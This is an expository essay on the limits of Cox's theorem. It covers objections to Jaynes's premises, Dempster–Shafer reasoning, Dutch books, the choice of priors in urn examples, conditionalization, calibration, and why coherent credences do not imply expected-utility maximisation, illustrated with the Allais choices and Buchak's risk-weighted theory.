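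An early commenter on LessWrong made a more basic objection, that Jaynes's list of four inputs that might determine the plausibility of a conjunction was arbitrary. Searching those four exhaustively doesn't rule out a fifth. The commenter asked why the plausibility of a conjunction shouldn't depend on the structure of the propositions themselves. For example, a person might multiply plausibilities when reasoning about dice but use the lowest one when reasoning about a chain of testimony.

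Another commenter suggested that since the truth of "A and B" depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true, its plausibility shouldn't depend on any further structure either. By the same reasoning, the plausibility of "A and B" would depend only on the separate plausibilities of A and B. That is false for a single toss of a fair coin, because heads and tails are equally plausible, yet "heads and heads" is possible and "heads and tails" is not.

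The objection is right about the elimination argument, but the condition has better support than Jaynes gave it. The existence of F means that equally plausible steps lead to equally plausible conclusions. Suppose the walker finds rain exactly as plausible as drawing a red ball from an urn, and a late train, given rain, exactly as plausible as a second red ball, given the first. The condition requires her to find "rain and a late train" exactly as plausible as "two red balls". If she disagrees, she needs to point to a difference between the two cases, most naturally that she knows the contents of the urn but is only guessing about trains. In that case, a single number for each plausibility doesn't capture something that matters to her, so her disagreement is with the premise that one number represents each plausibility.

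Dempster–Shafer theory supports this diagnosis. To condition on B, its users restrict every weighted set to the cases where B is true, discard any set with nothing left, and scale up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. The upper number for A given B is therefore the upper number for "A and B" divided by the upper number for B, so upper numbers obey the product rule as they stand. They break only the condition on "not", because heads on the untested coin and a certainty both have an upper number of 1, but the denial of heads also has 1 while the denial of the certainty has 0.

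*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) proposes Cox-style axioms meant to cover both probability and possibility theory, but its condition on "not" excludes possibility theory. The paper relaxes the condition on "and" to accommodate possibility theory, requiring F only to be non-decreasing, so that a conjunction can be as plausible as its less plausible step. It still uses a function for "not" that turns 1 into 0. In possibility theory, heads and tails on an untested coin are both fully possible and both get 1, so the same function would also have to turn 1 into 1.

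### No stated penalty

The commenter who called Jaynes's list arbitrary also complained that Jaynes and Yudkowsky make Cox's theorem sound like a Dutch book argument against non-Bayesians. But the theorem doesn't show that people who break one of its conditions will lose anything, and they may never have wanted to meet that condition. Another early commenter preferred Dutch book arguments because they are simpler and because some versions also develop a theory of decisions.

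A reasoner can break Cox's conditions without being exposed to a Dutch book. Suppose the Dempster–Shafer reasoner trades tickets that each pay $1 if a given proposition is true. She buys at any price up to her belief in the proposition and sells at any price down to her upper number for it. At least one probability function gives every proposition a probability no lower than her belief in it and no higher than her upper number. Under that function, she never buys a ticket for more than its expected value or sells one for less. Her expected profit is at least zero, so no set of these bets can lose money in every case.

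By contrast, the walker who reports the squares of her credences meets Cox's conditions but loses money if she treats her reports as prices. So a person can fail either test while passing the other. The usual Dutch book argument works against the Dempster–Shafer reasoner only if she must name one price at which she would both buy and sell. This requirement assumes a single number for each proposition, which she disputes, so the argument can't independently support Cox's premise.

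She may lose in a milder way, by missing a sure gain. Suppose someone offers her a ticket on heads and then a ticket on tails, each for 40 cents. Her belief in each outcome is 0, so she declines both, although together they cost 80 cents and are certain to pay a dollar. If she considers the two offers together, she buys both tickets, because her belief in "heads or tails" is 1. Whether she misses the 20 cents depends on how she plans a series of choices, and Cox's theorem contains nothing about choices.

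A defender can say that it is an advantage for Cox's argument not to rely on betting. Many propositions are unsuitable for betting, because nobody will ever settle them or because the reasoner doesn't care about money. Jaynes's robot has no preferences, so it has no reason to avoid a loss, but its designer can still ask whether its plausibilities are consistent. Cox's argument applies to such a reasoner and the Dutch book argument doesn't. The disadvantage is that the theorem can be no more compelling than its premises. A person who already wants one number per proposition and a uniform rule for combining them has strong reason to accept its conclusion, but anyone else has very little.

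### "All" and "some"

Jaynes described probability theory as extended logic. On Meaningness, Chapman objects that it extends only propositional logic, which ignores the internal structure of statements and so can't derive "Socrates is mortal" from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man". Predicate logic can make this inference because it represents objects and their properties, and has symbols for "for all" and "there exists". Chapman argues that probability theory by itself can't express relationships among several objects, and so can't be a complete theory of rationality.

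Chapman's main example starts from the belief, held by most people, that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father, 0.99 that Harold is, and 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Chapman asks how this should change one's belief in the generalisation, and says that probability theory does not cover this kind of reasoning from specific cases to general claims.

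Probability theory can bound the generalisation's probability in this case. If all three figures rest on the same evidence, the probability that at least one of the tests' conclusions is wrong is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. So the probability that Edward has two different fathers is at least 0.97. Since that would contradict the generalisation, the generalisation's probability is at most 0.03. Recognising the contradiction requires predicate logic, but the bounds follow from the probability axioms.

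*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply to Chapman, says much the same about his other examples. It argues that they depend mostly on notation and the ambiguity of English, and that none is a logical conclusion probability can't reach. But Van Horn, responding in July 2017, conceded Chapman's central claim that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic, which he had thought too obvious to mention. He said that Jaynes, who was not versed in mathematical logic, had failed to identify which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, people use predicate logic to build models of the world and reason about the models' properties.

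The concession matters little for a finite set of objects, because a propositional formula can replace a quantified statement. "All ten ravens are black" means the same as "the first raven is black, and the second is black", and so on to the tenth. Van Horn describes this translation in his 2017 paper. Similarly, "there exists" becomes a long "or".

Infinite sets cause trouble because Cox's rules connect only finitely many propositions at a time. They permit a reasoner to be certain, for every number *n*, that the first *n* ravens are black, and also certain that some raven isn't. She breaks no rule about "and", because no finite conjunction entails that all the ravens are black. An additional assumption about limits, like the one Terenin and Draper make, excludes her. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) goes further and proves that probabilities meeting a list of attractive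 criteria exist for the sentences of higher-order logic, which is more expressive. This shows that a reasoner can have well-behaved credences about general claims, but not that she must, because the paper doesn't derive them from Cox's premises.

Cox's premise that logically equivalent propositions must have the same plausibility is also much harder to satisfy in predicate logic. In propositional logic, a reasoner with enough time can always check whether two statements are equivalent by going through every combination of true and false. In predicate logic, no mechanical procedure can do this for every pair of statements, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936. A computer could satisfy the premise for some collections of sentences, but no program can guarantee it for all of them.

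### Nearly meeting the premises

Real reasoners will meet Cox's conditions only roughly, if at all. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* calls coherence "a very brittle thing" because someone who is approximately Bayesian still violates the conditions. If the theorem applied only to perfect reasoners, it would be unclear why imperfect ones should try to meet its conditions more closely.

Halpern's conjecture about closeness covers only reasoners who meet the conditions exactly, like the one in his counterexample. The earlier argument from coin tosses can be extended to give a partial answer for a reasoner who only nearly meets them. Suppose she again rates the N equally plausible outcomes of some tosses in the usual way, but makes small errors when rating conjunctions. If both steps of one argument are at least as plausible as the matching steps of another, she should rate the first conclusion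 at least as high as the second, but she may rate it lower than the second by up to some small amount ε.

For any A and B, let *x* be her plausibility for A given B, and *y* her plausibility for B. Rounding *x* and *y* down and then up to the nearest coin propositions, as before, shows that her plausibility for "A and B" is within ε + 2/N of *x* × *y*. A similar argument shows that if she is equally careless about "not", her plausibilities for a proposition and its denial add up to within ε + 1/N of 1. With twenty tosses and an ε of 0.01, she is never off by much more than one percentage point, so small lapses in coherence lead to only small departures from the probability rules.

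The guarantee weakens when she learns something surprising. Conditionalizing on B divides by the old credence in B, which magnifies errors when that credence is small. If she gave B a plausibility of 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the conjunction can make her plausibility for A given B wrong by 0.2. More coin tosses don't help, because they shrink 2/N but not ε. A reasoner whose opinions look almost perfectly Bayesian today may therefore be disposed to update in a far from Bayesian way after an unlikely observation.

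The argument also assumes that she recognises logically equivalent propositions, and limited reasoners often fall far short of this. For example, the axioms of arithmetic determine whether the billionth decimal digit of the square root of 2 is even, so given those axioms, Cox's premises require the claim that it is even to have a plausibility of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't done the calculation will sensibly say about 1/2, which is too large an error for any small value of ε to cover.

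## Does the theorem say how to learn, or which priors to hold?

Anyone who accepts all of Cox's premises, including density or a substitute for it, must have credences that are probabilities on some scale. But the theorem doesn't give her a prior or a reason to update it by conditionalization, and she needs both to be a Bayesian reasoner.

### Ten red balls

An urn holds 24 balls, each red or white. Someone draws ten at random without putting any back, and all ten are red. How probable is it that the next ball is red too?

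Ruth, Colin and Meg give different answers. Before the draws, Ruth thought every number of red balls from 0 to 24 was equally likely. Colin thought somebody had tossed a fair coin to decide each ball's colour. Meg thought the urn held 12 red and 12 white balls.

| | First ball red | First ten all red | Next ball red, after ten reds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/2 | 1/11 | 11/12 |
| Colin | 1/2 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |
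| Meg | 1/2 | 1/29,716 | 1/7 |

Ruth gave ten reds in a row a probability of 1/11 and eleven in a row a probability of 1/12, so after ten reds her probability that the next ball is red is 11/12. Colin thinks the first ten balls carry no information about the eleventh. Meg thinks only 2 of the remaining 14 balls are red. All three obey the sum and product rules and conditionalize, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one answer to another.

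Yudkowsky made the same point with a smaller urn in *Inductive Bias* (2007). After three reds are drawn from an urn of ten balls, Ruth's kind of prior gives 4/5 for the next red and Meg's gives 2/7. If a monkey filled the urn, choosing red one time in four, the probability stays at 1/4 whatever is drawn. In a follow-up, *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007), he argued that a reasoner's prior is her whole assignment of probabilities to sequences of colours, not just her 1/2 for the first ball. That assignment determines in advance how she will respond to any draws.

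One can build such a prior from any forecasting rule by multiplying the rule's forecasts for each ball in a sequence. A commenter on the follow-up wrote a short program that does this. One of the rules included is the reverse of Ruth's, and after ten reds it gives the next red a probability of 1/12. Someone who used this rule would expect red less and less as a run of reds went on, and she would be as coherent as Ruth. The product rule therefore allows any way of forecasting the next ball from the earlier ones.

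Any of these priors could be the right one in some situation. Jaynes imagines a large supply of urns that all have the same known contents, with a fresh urn for each draw. A reasoner who knows this should ignore the earlier draws, however many there are. If she knows that the urns are alike but not what they contain, she can learn something about the rest from each draw.

### Indifference and maximum entropy

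After deriving the sum and product rules, Jaynes writes that the robot still can't begin a calculation, because the rules provide no starting values. He then turns to two requirements he has "not yet used". The robot must take all its evidence into account, and it must assign equal plausibilities whenever its knowledge is the same.

He derives the principle of indifference from the demand about equal knowledge. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of *n* propositions is true and has no information that favours any of them. If two propositions swap labels, the robot knows exactly as much about the relabelled list as about the original, so it must assign the same numbers in the same places. But the two propositions have changed places, so their probabilities must be equal. Repeating the argument for every pair gives each proposition a probability of 1/*n*.

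This is a good argument when the robot's information really does treat the propositions alike. For the urn, one must first decide which propositions those are. There are 25 possible numbers of red balls, and treating them alike gives Ruth's prior. There are 2^24 ways to colour the individual balls, nearly 17 million, and treating those alike gives Colin's. The philosopher Sven Neth discusses the same choice using green and blue emeralds. If someone is indifferent over all sequences of colours and then finds that 99 emeralds out of 100 are green, her probability that the last is green is still 1/2. Neth traces the observation to George Boole in 1854. (Van Horn's theorem of 2017, which does fix numerical values, would side with Colin if the premise stated only that each ball is red or white.)

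The obvious symmetries don't decide between the two. Exchanging any two balls leaves Ruth's, Colin's and Meg's priors unchanged, and so does exchanging red and white throughout. To get her prior, Ruth must also treat "no red balls" like "twelve red balls", although no relabelling of balls or colours turns one into the other. *Elementary parameter estimation*, a set of notes on Jaynes's book, explains another way to reach her prior. If each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, and she considers every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely, every number of red balls is equally likely. But this relies on a judgment of indifference about the chance.

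Jaynes could reply that the three people have different information, so they need not agree. Meg clearly does have different information, since she thinks she knows the urn's contents. But the reply doesn't help someone who knows only that the urn holds 24 balls, each red or white, and wants to know which prior represents that information.

Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy extends indifference to cases where the reasoner knows a little more. She chooses the probability assignment with the highest entropy among those that fit what she knows. The entropy of a set of probabilities is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the possibilities, and it is largest when they are all equal. Suppose she knows only that the expected number of red balls among 24 is 18. If she maximises entropy over colourings, each ball independently has a 3/4 chance of being red, so after ten reds the next still has a 3/4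 chance. If she maximises it over the number of red balls instead, she gets a different prior, so she still has to choose what to count.

She also needs to know when an observation justifies such a constraint. A commenter on *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, a LessWrong post, asked how people get from an average in past data to the claim that the expected value for the next observation must equal it. All ten draws from the urn were red, so anyone who imposed that proportion as the expected value for the next draw would have to be certain of red. Ruth, who conditionalizes, gives red a probability of 11/12.

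These principles are additions to Cox's theorem, and Jaynes presents them that way. In his preface, he says that methods for assigning probabilities from incomplete information make up half of the probability theory that people need in applications. He calls the search for such methods open-ended because there is no limit to the kinds of information a problem may contain.

### Before and after the draws

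Suppose that after seeing the ten red balls, Ruth decides Colin was right about the coin after all, and changes her probability that the next ball is red from 11/12 to 1/2. Has she broken one of Cox's conditions?

Before the draws, her credence in an eleventh red given ten reds was 11/12, as the product rule required. After the draws, she has Colin's credences, which also obey the product rule. Cox's conditions constrain a single plausibility function, and Ruth has had two, one after the other. Writing Bel₀ for the old one and Bel₁ for the new one, conditionalization is the further requirement that

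Bel₁(A | C) = Bel₀(A | B and C)

where B is what she has learned and C is her earlier background information. One can apply Cox's theorem to Bel₀ and again to Bel₁, and conclude that both are probabilities on some scale. Neither application yields an equation that contains both functions.

A follower of Jaynes would deny that there are two functions. On Jaynes's reading, Bel(A|B) is the belief in A of a reasoner whose information is B. When Ruth's information grows from C to "B and C", her credence in A therefore has to be Bel(A | B and C), by definition. Yudkowsky takes a similar view in the comments on *Inductive Bias*. When a reader mentioned people who are slow to update their priors, he replied that priors don't update at all, and that a prior over sequences "does not change over time; it is outside time."

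This closes the gap by assuming that one function describes the reasoner for her whole life. That is a reasonable design decision for a robot, since its makers can install one function and leave it alone. But Ruth wants to know why she must keep the function she started with, and a definition doesn't give her a reason to.

Jaynes does have a premise that might support conditionalization. If equal knowledge must yield equal plausibilities at different times as well as in different problems, then Ruth's earlier judgment of what ten reds would show should match her later judgment of what they did show. But Jaynes derived the sum and product rules before using this desideratum, so conditionalization would rest on it and not on Cox's part of the argument. If Ruth's two judgments differed, the premise would also show only that one of them was mistaken, and she could say that her mistake was the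 uniform prior.

The reading also assumes that B describes everything Ruth has learned. Suppose a helper looks into the urn and shows her only red balls, stopping at ten or when he runs out. He shows her ten. Ruth has learned that these ten balls are red and that the helper was able to find ten. Any urn with at least ten red balls would have produced this result, so the 15 possibilities from 10 to 24 remain equally likely. On average, 7 of the 14 remaining balls are red, so her credence that a random draw from them will be red should be 1/2. If she took B to be "ten random draws were red", she would wrongly answer 11/12. Jaynes's demand that the robot use all its evidence covers this case, but it is again a separate demand.

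A reader of *Inductive Bias* questioned whether people have the required conditional credences in advance. In the reader's example, John is on time for 30% of his meetings, but after he gets a reprimand, the reader puts the chance that he will be on time at 95%. The reader doubted that people think as if 95% had always been their credence in punctuality given a reprimand, though one could describe them that way. Yudkowsky suggested calling the 95% a "current belief". He also argued that even an AI that rewrites its own code can count as having one prior over sequences, which already includes the effects of the rewriting.

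That redescription makes conditionalization very easy to satisfy. Ruth's forecasts followed her original rule for ten balls and then changed to 1/2, and a coherent prior generates exactly those forecasts. It gives eleven reds a probability of 1/11 × 1/2 = 1/22. Ruth violated conditionalization only because she had earlier given eleven reds a probability of 1/12. If she had never formed a view about eleven reds, nobody could show from her forecasts alone that she had violated it.

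### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Neither Cox nor Paris assumes that the order of two pieces of evidence doesn't matter. But this is the only premise Yudkowsky names when he summarizes Cox's theorem in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which makes the theorem sound like a result about learning.

The closest thing to a learning rule in the theorem's premises is the logical fact that "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A". Jaynes's robot can find the plausibility of this proposition by judging B and then A supposing B, or by judging A and then B supposing A, and it must get the same number either way. But both calculations use the same information, so the robot learns nothing from either.

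If a reasoner conditionalizes, she can learn A and B in either order and end up with the same credences, which are her original credences given "A and B". If she doesn't conditionalize, she can meet all of Cox's conditions at every moment and still give extra weight to whatever she heard last.

Adding Yudkowsky's premise would not establish conditionalization either. If the walker counts every weather forecast twice, a prediction of rain moves her credence from 0.3 to 0.84, whereas conditionalizing would move it to 0.6. If she then hears a second, independent forecaster, her final credence is the same whichever forecaster spoke first. Her credences are always probabilities, but she consistently overreacts to the forecasts.

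### Coherence, convergence and calibration

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, the 2025 LessWrong post, questions why anyone should care about coherence and puts two other properties ahead of it. One is convergence, which means that a reasoner should approach the truth given enough data. (Statisticians call this "consistency", but Jaynes used that word for something else.) The other is calibration, which means that about 90% of the things to which she gives a probability of 90% should happen.

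The post defines coherence as always updating by conditioning, and its author later agreed in the comments that it means obeying the probability axioms. Colin meets both definitions and can still fail both of the author's tests. Suppose the balls come from a machine that never stops, and nine in every ten are red. If Colin treats each ball like a fair coin toss, then after a million balls he still gives the next one a 50% chance of being red. When he forecasts a 50% chance of red, the ball is red 90% of the time.

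He would have learned from the draws if he had given just a 1% probability to Ruth's view that the chance of red might be anything from 0 to 1. After ten reds in a row, his credence in another red would be 0.70, and after twenty it would be 0.95, about the same as hers. Yudkowsky made this point in 2007, writing that a mixture of several priors is itself a coherent prior that can learn whichever pattern is present. The post accepts that in simple problems a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually reach it, but Cox's theorem doesn't require her to give the truth any probability.

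Bayesian methods can fail to converge in harder problems, where the unknown is a whole curve or a law of nature and the possibilities have infinitely many dimensions. The post cites work by the statisticians David Freedman and Persi Diaconis that shows such failures. When a reader raised their work with Yudkowsky in 2007, he replied that he hadn't read the paper and was an "infinite set atheist", but that poor priors can easily fail to learn. The post argues that rejecting infinities doesn't avoid the problem, because in large finite problems it appears as very slow learning. Its author thinks that carefully chosen priors usually work. But Yudkowsky's ideal requires people to use a prior only to summarise what they know, and someone who picks one because it converges is no longer doing that.

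On calibration, the post points out that every coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, however wrong she is. Colin would regard 900,000 reds in a million as an astonishing coincidence, and would expect half of the next million to be red. The post also imagines a programmer who tests a method for estimating a physical constant on simulated data, where she knows the right answer. The method reports ranges labelled "95%", and only 1% of them contain the constant. She would look for a bug, and it wouldn't reassure her to hear that the ranges followed coherently from a prior. Some frequentist methods, by contrast, guarantee calibration even with limited data. (They have assumptions of their own, usually that the order of the observations carries no information.)

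One commenter wrote of coherence and calibration, "Clearly we want both!" The author answered that a person can't always have both. If she picks a method for its guaranteed calibration, her conclusions generally won't follow from her prior.

The same commenter asked why a prior that captured all of someone's information would be far from the truth, and suggested that bad priors are a misuse of the method. The author replied that this assumes what it needs to prove. A prior normally comes from earlier learning, so assuming that it is near the truth means assuming that the earlier learning went well. The author is right that coherence doesn't guarantee this. To defend the method this way, the commenter would need a theory of which prior a given body of information supports, and even for the simple urn with 24 balls, indifference and maximum entropy allow more than one.

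A self-described Bayesian accepted most of the post's mathematics but thought it missed the larger picture. Frequentist theory allows any function of the data as an estimate, while Bayesian thinking narrows the field to a much smaller set of methods, which this commenter had found to be enough in practice. The post also says no prior that is a genuine probability distribution can yield exactly the estimates of ordinary linear regression, because those estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average whatever the true values are. The commenter disputed this example and recommended using a genuine but very wide prior, since the difference shouldn't matter in practice. The author agreed about the practice but took the example as evidence against Yudkowsky's law, because here the Bayesian method approximates the frequentist one rather than the reverse.

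The same Bayesian argued that calibration and similar properties are only proxies for what people want from a method, and that pursuing one of them too hard will damage something else. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, the walker can be perfectly calibrated by ignoring the forecaster and saying 30% every morning. If she listens to him and conditionalizes, she says 60% on some days and about 14% on the others. As long as her figures for his reliability are accurate, she is just as well calibrated and has a much better idea of when to take an umbrella.

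## Does having probabilities make an agent maximise expected utility?

A reasoner can meet all of Cox's conditions, start from a sensible prior and conditionalise on everything she learns, and still not maximise expected utility. None of Cox's premises is about outcomes, actions or preferences, so they imply nothing about what she will or ought to choose. As Thornley writes of the theorem, "it says nothing about an agent's preferences".

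In *Decision theory, historical background* (2003), a chapter of his book, Jaynes discusses a robot that must accept a batch, reject it or test it again, and writes that "nothing in probability theory per se" fixes the point at which the robot should change its decision. That point also depends on what mistakes and further tests cost. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a batch is sound. If shipping a faulty batch costs five times as much as scrapping a sound one, shipping has the lower expected cost (0.1 × 5 = 0.5, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for scrapping). If it costs twenty times as much, the expected cost of shipping rises to 2, and the robot should scrap the batch.

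Knowing the costs isn't enough either, because this calculation also took their probability-weighted average. A robot that considered only the worst possible cost, as the walker did when she took her umbrella, would scrap the batch in both cases.

### Four agents with the same beliefs

Having probabilities doesn't make an agent maximise expected utility, because agents can share all their beliefs and still choose differently. Suppose four agents have the same credences as the walker, including 0.3 for rain before the forecast and 0.6 after it. They conditionalize on the same evidence, so they always agree on probabilities. Only Una maximises expected utility. Ivy has incomplete preferences, a mechanical predictor has no preferences, and Rosa has an unusual attitude to risk.

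Ivy can have either her grandmother's piano or a month in Japan, and she doesn't prefer one to the other. She isn't indifferent between them either. If she were, an extra $100 with the piano would make her prefer it to Japan, and it doesn't. A utility function would have to give the piano a higher number than Japan, a lower one or the same one. A higher or lower number would imply a preference she doesn't have, and the same number would imply that she is indifferent. So no utility function represents her preferences. Her credences can't supply the missing preference, because she already knows what both options involve.

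The predictor reports 0.6 when someone asks it about rain after the forecast. It doesn't rank outcomes, including being right and being switched off. An observer could assign it a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, and then anything it did would count as maximising expected utility. But the same description fits a stone, and it rules out no behaviour. (Whether engineers could build a powerful predictor without goals is a separate question.)

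Ivy may be irrational, and the predictor may not really be an agent, but showing either would require a premise about preference or agency. The four agree on everything that Cox's premises, conditionalization and the choice of priors cover.

### Rosa and the Allais choices

No utility function fits Rosa's ranking, though this is harder to see because she ranks every option using her probabilities. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the 1950s that shows why. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the agent will get one at random.

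| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The agent chooses between 1A and 1B, and separately between 2A and 2B. Most people prefer 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A, as Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*. In the first choice, they would rather have a certain million than take a 1% risk of getting nothing. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a chance at the larger prize.

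No expected-utility maximiser who cares only about the prizes can choose this way. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, whatever those are. Preferring 1A to 1B requires

*b* > 0.01*a* + 0.89*b* + 0.10*c*

and subtracting 0.89*b* from both sides gives

0.11*b* > 0.01*a* + 0.10*c*

Preferring 2B to 2A requires

0.90*a* + 0.10*c* > 0.89*a* + 0.11*b*

and subtracting 0.89*a* from both sides gives

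0.01*a* + 0.10*c* > 0.11*b*

The table shows why the two results contradict each other. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in 1A as in 1B, and the same in 2A as in 2B, so they cancel out of each comparison of expected utilities. The other eleven tickets offer the same choice in both pairs.

This also rules out the usual explanation of caution, that a second million is worth less to a person than the first. A lower value for the second million would change *a*, *b* and *c*, but the contradiction holds whatever their values are.

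Rosa makes both popular choices. Her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. To value a gamble, she starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible increase in utility, multiplied by the *square* of her probability of doing at least that well.

- 1A gives her 1 for certain, so its value is 1² × 1 = 1.
- 1B gives her a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of going on to $5 million, so its value is 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901.
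- 2A gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, so its value is 0.11² = 0.0121.
- 2B gives her a 10% chance of both improvements, so its value is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02.

So she prefers 1A and 2B. Una, with the same utilities and probabilities, gets 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20 for 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B, so she prefers 1B and 2B.

The squares mean that Rosa values a gamble as if she had to play it twice, independently, and keep the worse result. In 1B, the chance that both plays win something is 0.99², and the chance that both win $5 million is 0.10². Playing 1A twice doesn't lower its value, because it always gives the same result.

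### Buchak's theory of risk

Rosa's rule is one case of a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, lists a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on. If *p*₂ is the probability of getting at least the outcome worth *u*₂, and likewise for the others, the gamble's value is

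*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The function *r* describes the agent's attitude to risk. It must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it must never decrease in between. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) concludes from this that the theory permits every set of preferences that expected utility permits, and many more.

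In Buchak's own example, a man can take a dull, stable job, worth 4 to him, or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (worth 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (worth 4), a 29% chance of great success (worth 6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (worth 7). So he is certain of at least 1, with an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of another 1 beyond that. Even with these probabilities and utilities fixed, the start-up's value to him depends on *r*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, it is worth 4.01, slightly more than the job, so he should join. If he squares the probabilities, as Rosa does, it is worth 3.10 and he should take the stable job. If he takes their square roots, he gives more weight to the good outcomes, and the start-up is worth 4.88.

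Buchak argues that all three attitudes can be rational. On her view, decision theory describes how to take suitable means to one's ends. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), she points out that a person who knows how much she values each outcome, and how likely each action is to produce it, may still not know what to do. She also has to decide how readily to give up a secure, modest result for a chance of a much better one. Expected utility theory requires her to go by the average and ignore the minimum, the maximum and the spread, except where these affect how she values particular outcomes. Buchak thinks people are free to decide this for themselves, as they decide how much to value money or leisure.

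This is most persuasive for choices a person makes once. If the man could join a hundred independent start-ups and receive their average result, he would almost certainly get about 4.01, and his attitude to risk would hardly matter. But he has one career, so a strategy's good average over many careers is a weaker reason for him to adopt it.

Buchak denies that Rosa is just a pessimist, who treats bad outcomes as more likely than they are. The lottery supports this, because Rosa gives ticket 1 a probability of 1% whether it pays nothing or a million, whereas a pessimist would raise the probability of whichever ticket carried the worst prize. This matters because many of the economists' earlier alternatives to expected utility replaced ordinary probabilities with numbers that don't add up properly. An agent who used such numbers would break the probability axioms, so she couldn't show that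 probabilities are compatible with a different rule of choice. Rosa's probabilities do add up, and she applies the squaring afterwards, when she decides what a gamble is worth.

### Three ways to answer the Allais choices

A reviewer of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* distinguishes three responses to the choices: give up expected utility theory (as Buchak does), call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the theory.

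Allais preferences are common, but critics who call them irrational can fairly say that this proves little. Ahmed remarks that the mismatch between theory and practice may be "neither here nor there" for a theory about how people ought to choose. Many people also misjudge probabilities, and nobody revises the probability axioms to suit them. Some critics make a more serious argument, that people with Allais preferences can lose money through a series of trades, but it concerns preferences and doesn't rely on Cox's theorem.

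The proposal to redescribe the outcomes relies on the fact that someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing 1B gets nothing and also knows that she turned down a certain million. If this outcome has a utility of −*d* instead of 0, the expected utility of 1B is 0.89 + 0.20 − 0.01*d*, which is less than 1 whenever *d* is greater than 9. An expected-utility maximiser will therefore make the popular choices if regret would lower her utility by more than nine times the utility of the million.

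Some people may feel regret, but Rosa doesn't, since she cares only about the prizes. A defender of expected utility could insist that she must feel it because otherwise she wouldn't fit the theory, but then no choices between these four gambles could count against the theory. Buchak also argues in her book that her own theory isn't expected utility with more complicated outcomes.

Buchak's theory has its own difficulty, because a million dollars isn't a final outcome. How good it is depends on the rest of the winner's life. Suppose that, whatever prize Rosa wins, later luck has an even chance of adding 1 to her utility or adding nothing. Option 1A is no longer safe, and its value is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. The value of 1B is 0.995² + 0.545² + 0.05², or about 1.29, so Rosa now prefers 1B. She still prefers 2B, so the pattern that the theory was meant to explain has disappeared. Her attitude to risk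 hasn't changed, but the lottery's 1% risk now matters little beside the uncertainty about the rest of her life. Buchak responds to commentators' objections about the Allais choices and Dutch books in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

This difficulty weakens the Allais choices as evidence that ordinary people follow Buchak's theory. Rosa is still a counterexample, because we can suppose that the lottery's prizes are final, with nothing left to chance after the draw. Her credences are then coherent, but no utility function over those prizes can fit her preferences.

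### Could choices define credences?

The best reply to this argument is that the four agents could not share their beliefs in the first place. This depends on what makes it true that Rosa's credence in rain is 0.3. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief, roughly, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". If a credence is just whatever plays a certain part in producing choices, we can't attribute probabilities to an agent first and ask about her choices afterwards. We have to attribute probabilities and utilities together, to explain what she does.

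Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, defends a careful version of this view. He begins with a ticket that pays $1 if some proposition is true, and a formula that connects credence with the ticket's utility:

credence = (U(ticket) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

The formula gives an agent a credence of 0.3 if the ticket's utility lies 30% of the way from the utility of nothing to the utility of a dollar. This is right for Una, because the formula is derived from expected utility theory, but wrong for Rosa. Suppose that, for small sums, her utility is proportional to money. A ticket on rain is then worth 0.3² = 0.09 dollars to her, and a ticket on a dry day 0.7² = 0.49 dollars. She won't sell a ticket on rain for 9 cents, however. If she sells one, at worst she keeps the price and pays out a dollar. Her 70% chance of avoiding the payment is worth only 49 cents to her, so she needs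 at least 51 cents to sell, and neither 9 nor 51 cents matches her credence of 0.3.

Elliott doesn't use the formula as a definition, and he accepts that there are good counterexamples to it. In one, by the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, a Zen monk believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but he is indifferent among all things and has no interest in betting. He is much like the predictor. If two such monks disagree about the mountain, their preferences can't distinguish them, because neither has any.

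Elliott agrees that such monks are possible, but asks what they *would* prefer if they had desires. He imagines a transparent robot with one compartment for its beliefs and another for its desires. Investigators can hold the beliefs fixed and vary the desires to map all the preferences that a state of belief would produce. Two robots that want nothing behave alike, even if one gives rain a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.6. But if someone makes both of them want dollars, they will put different values on a ticket that pays out if it rains. A state of belief can therefore have a distinctive connection with choice even in an agent who never chooses.

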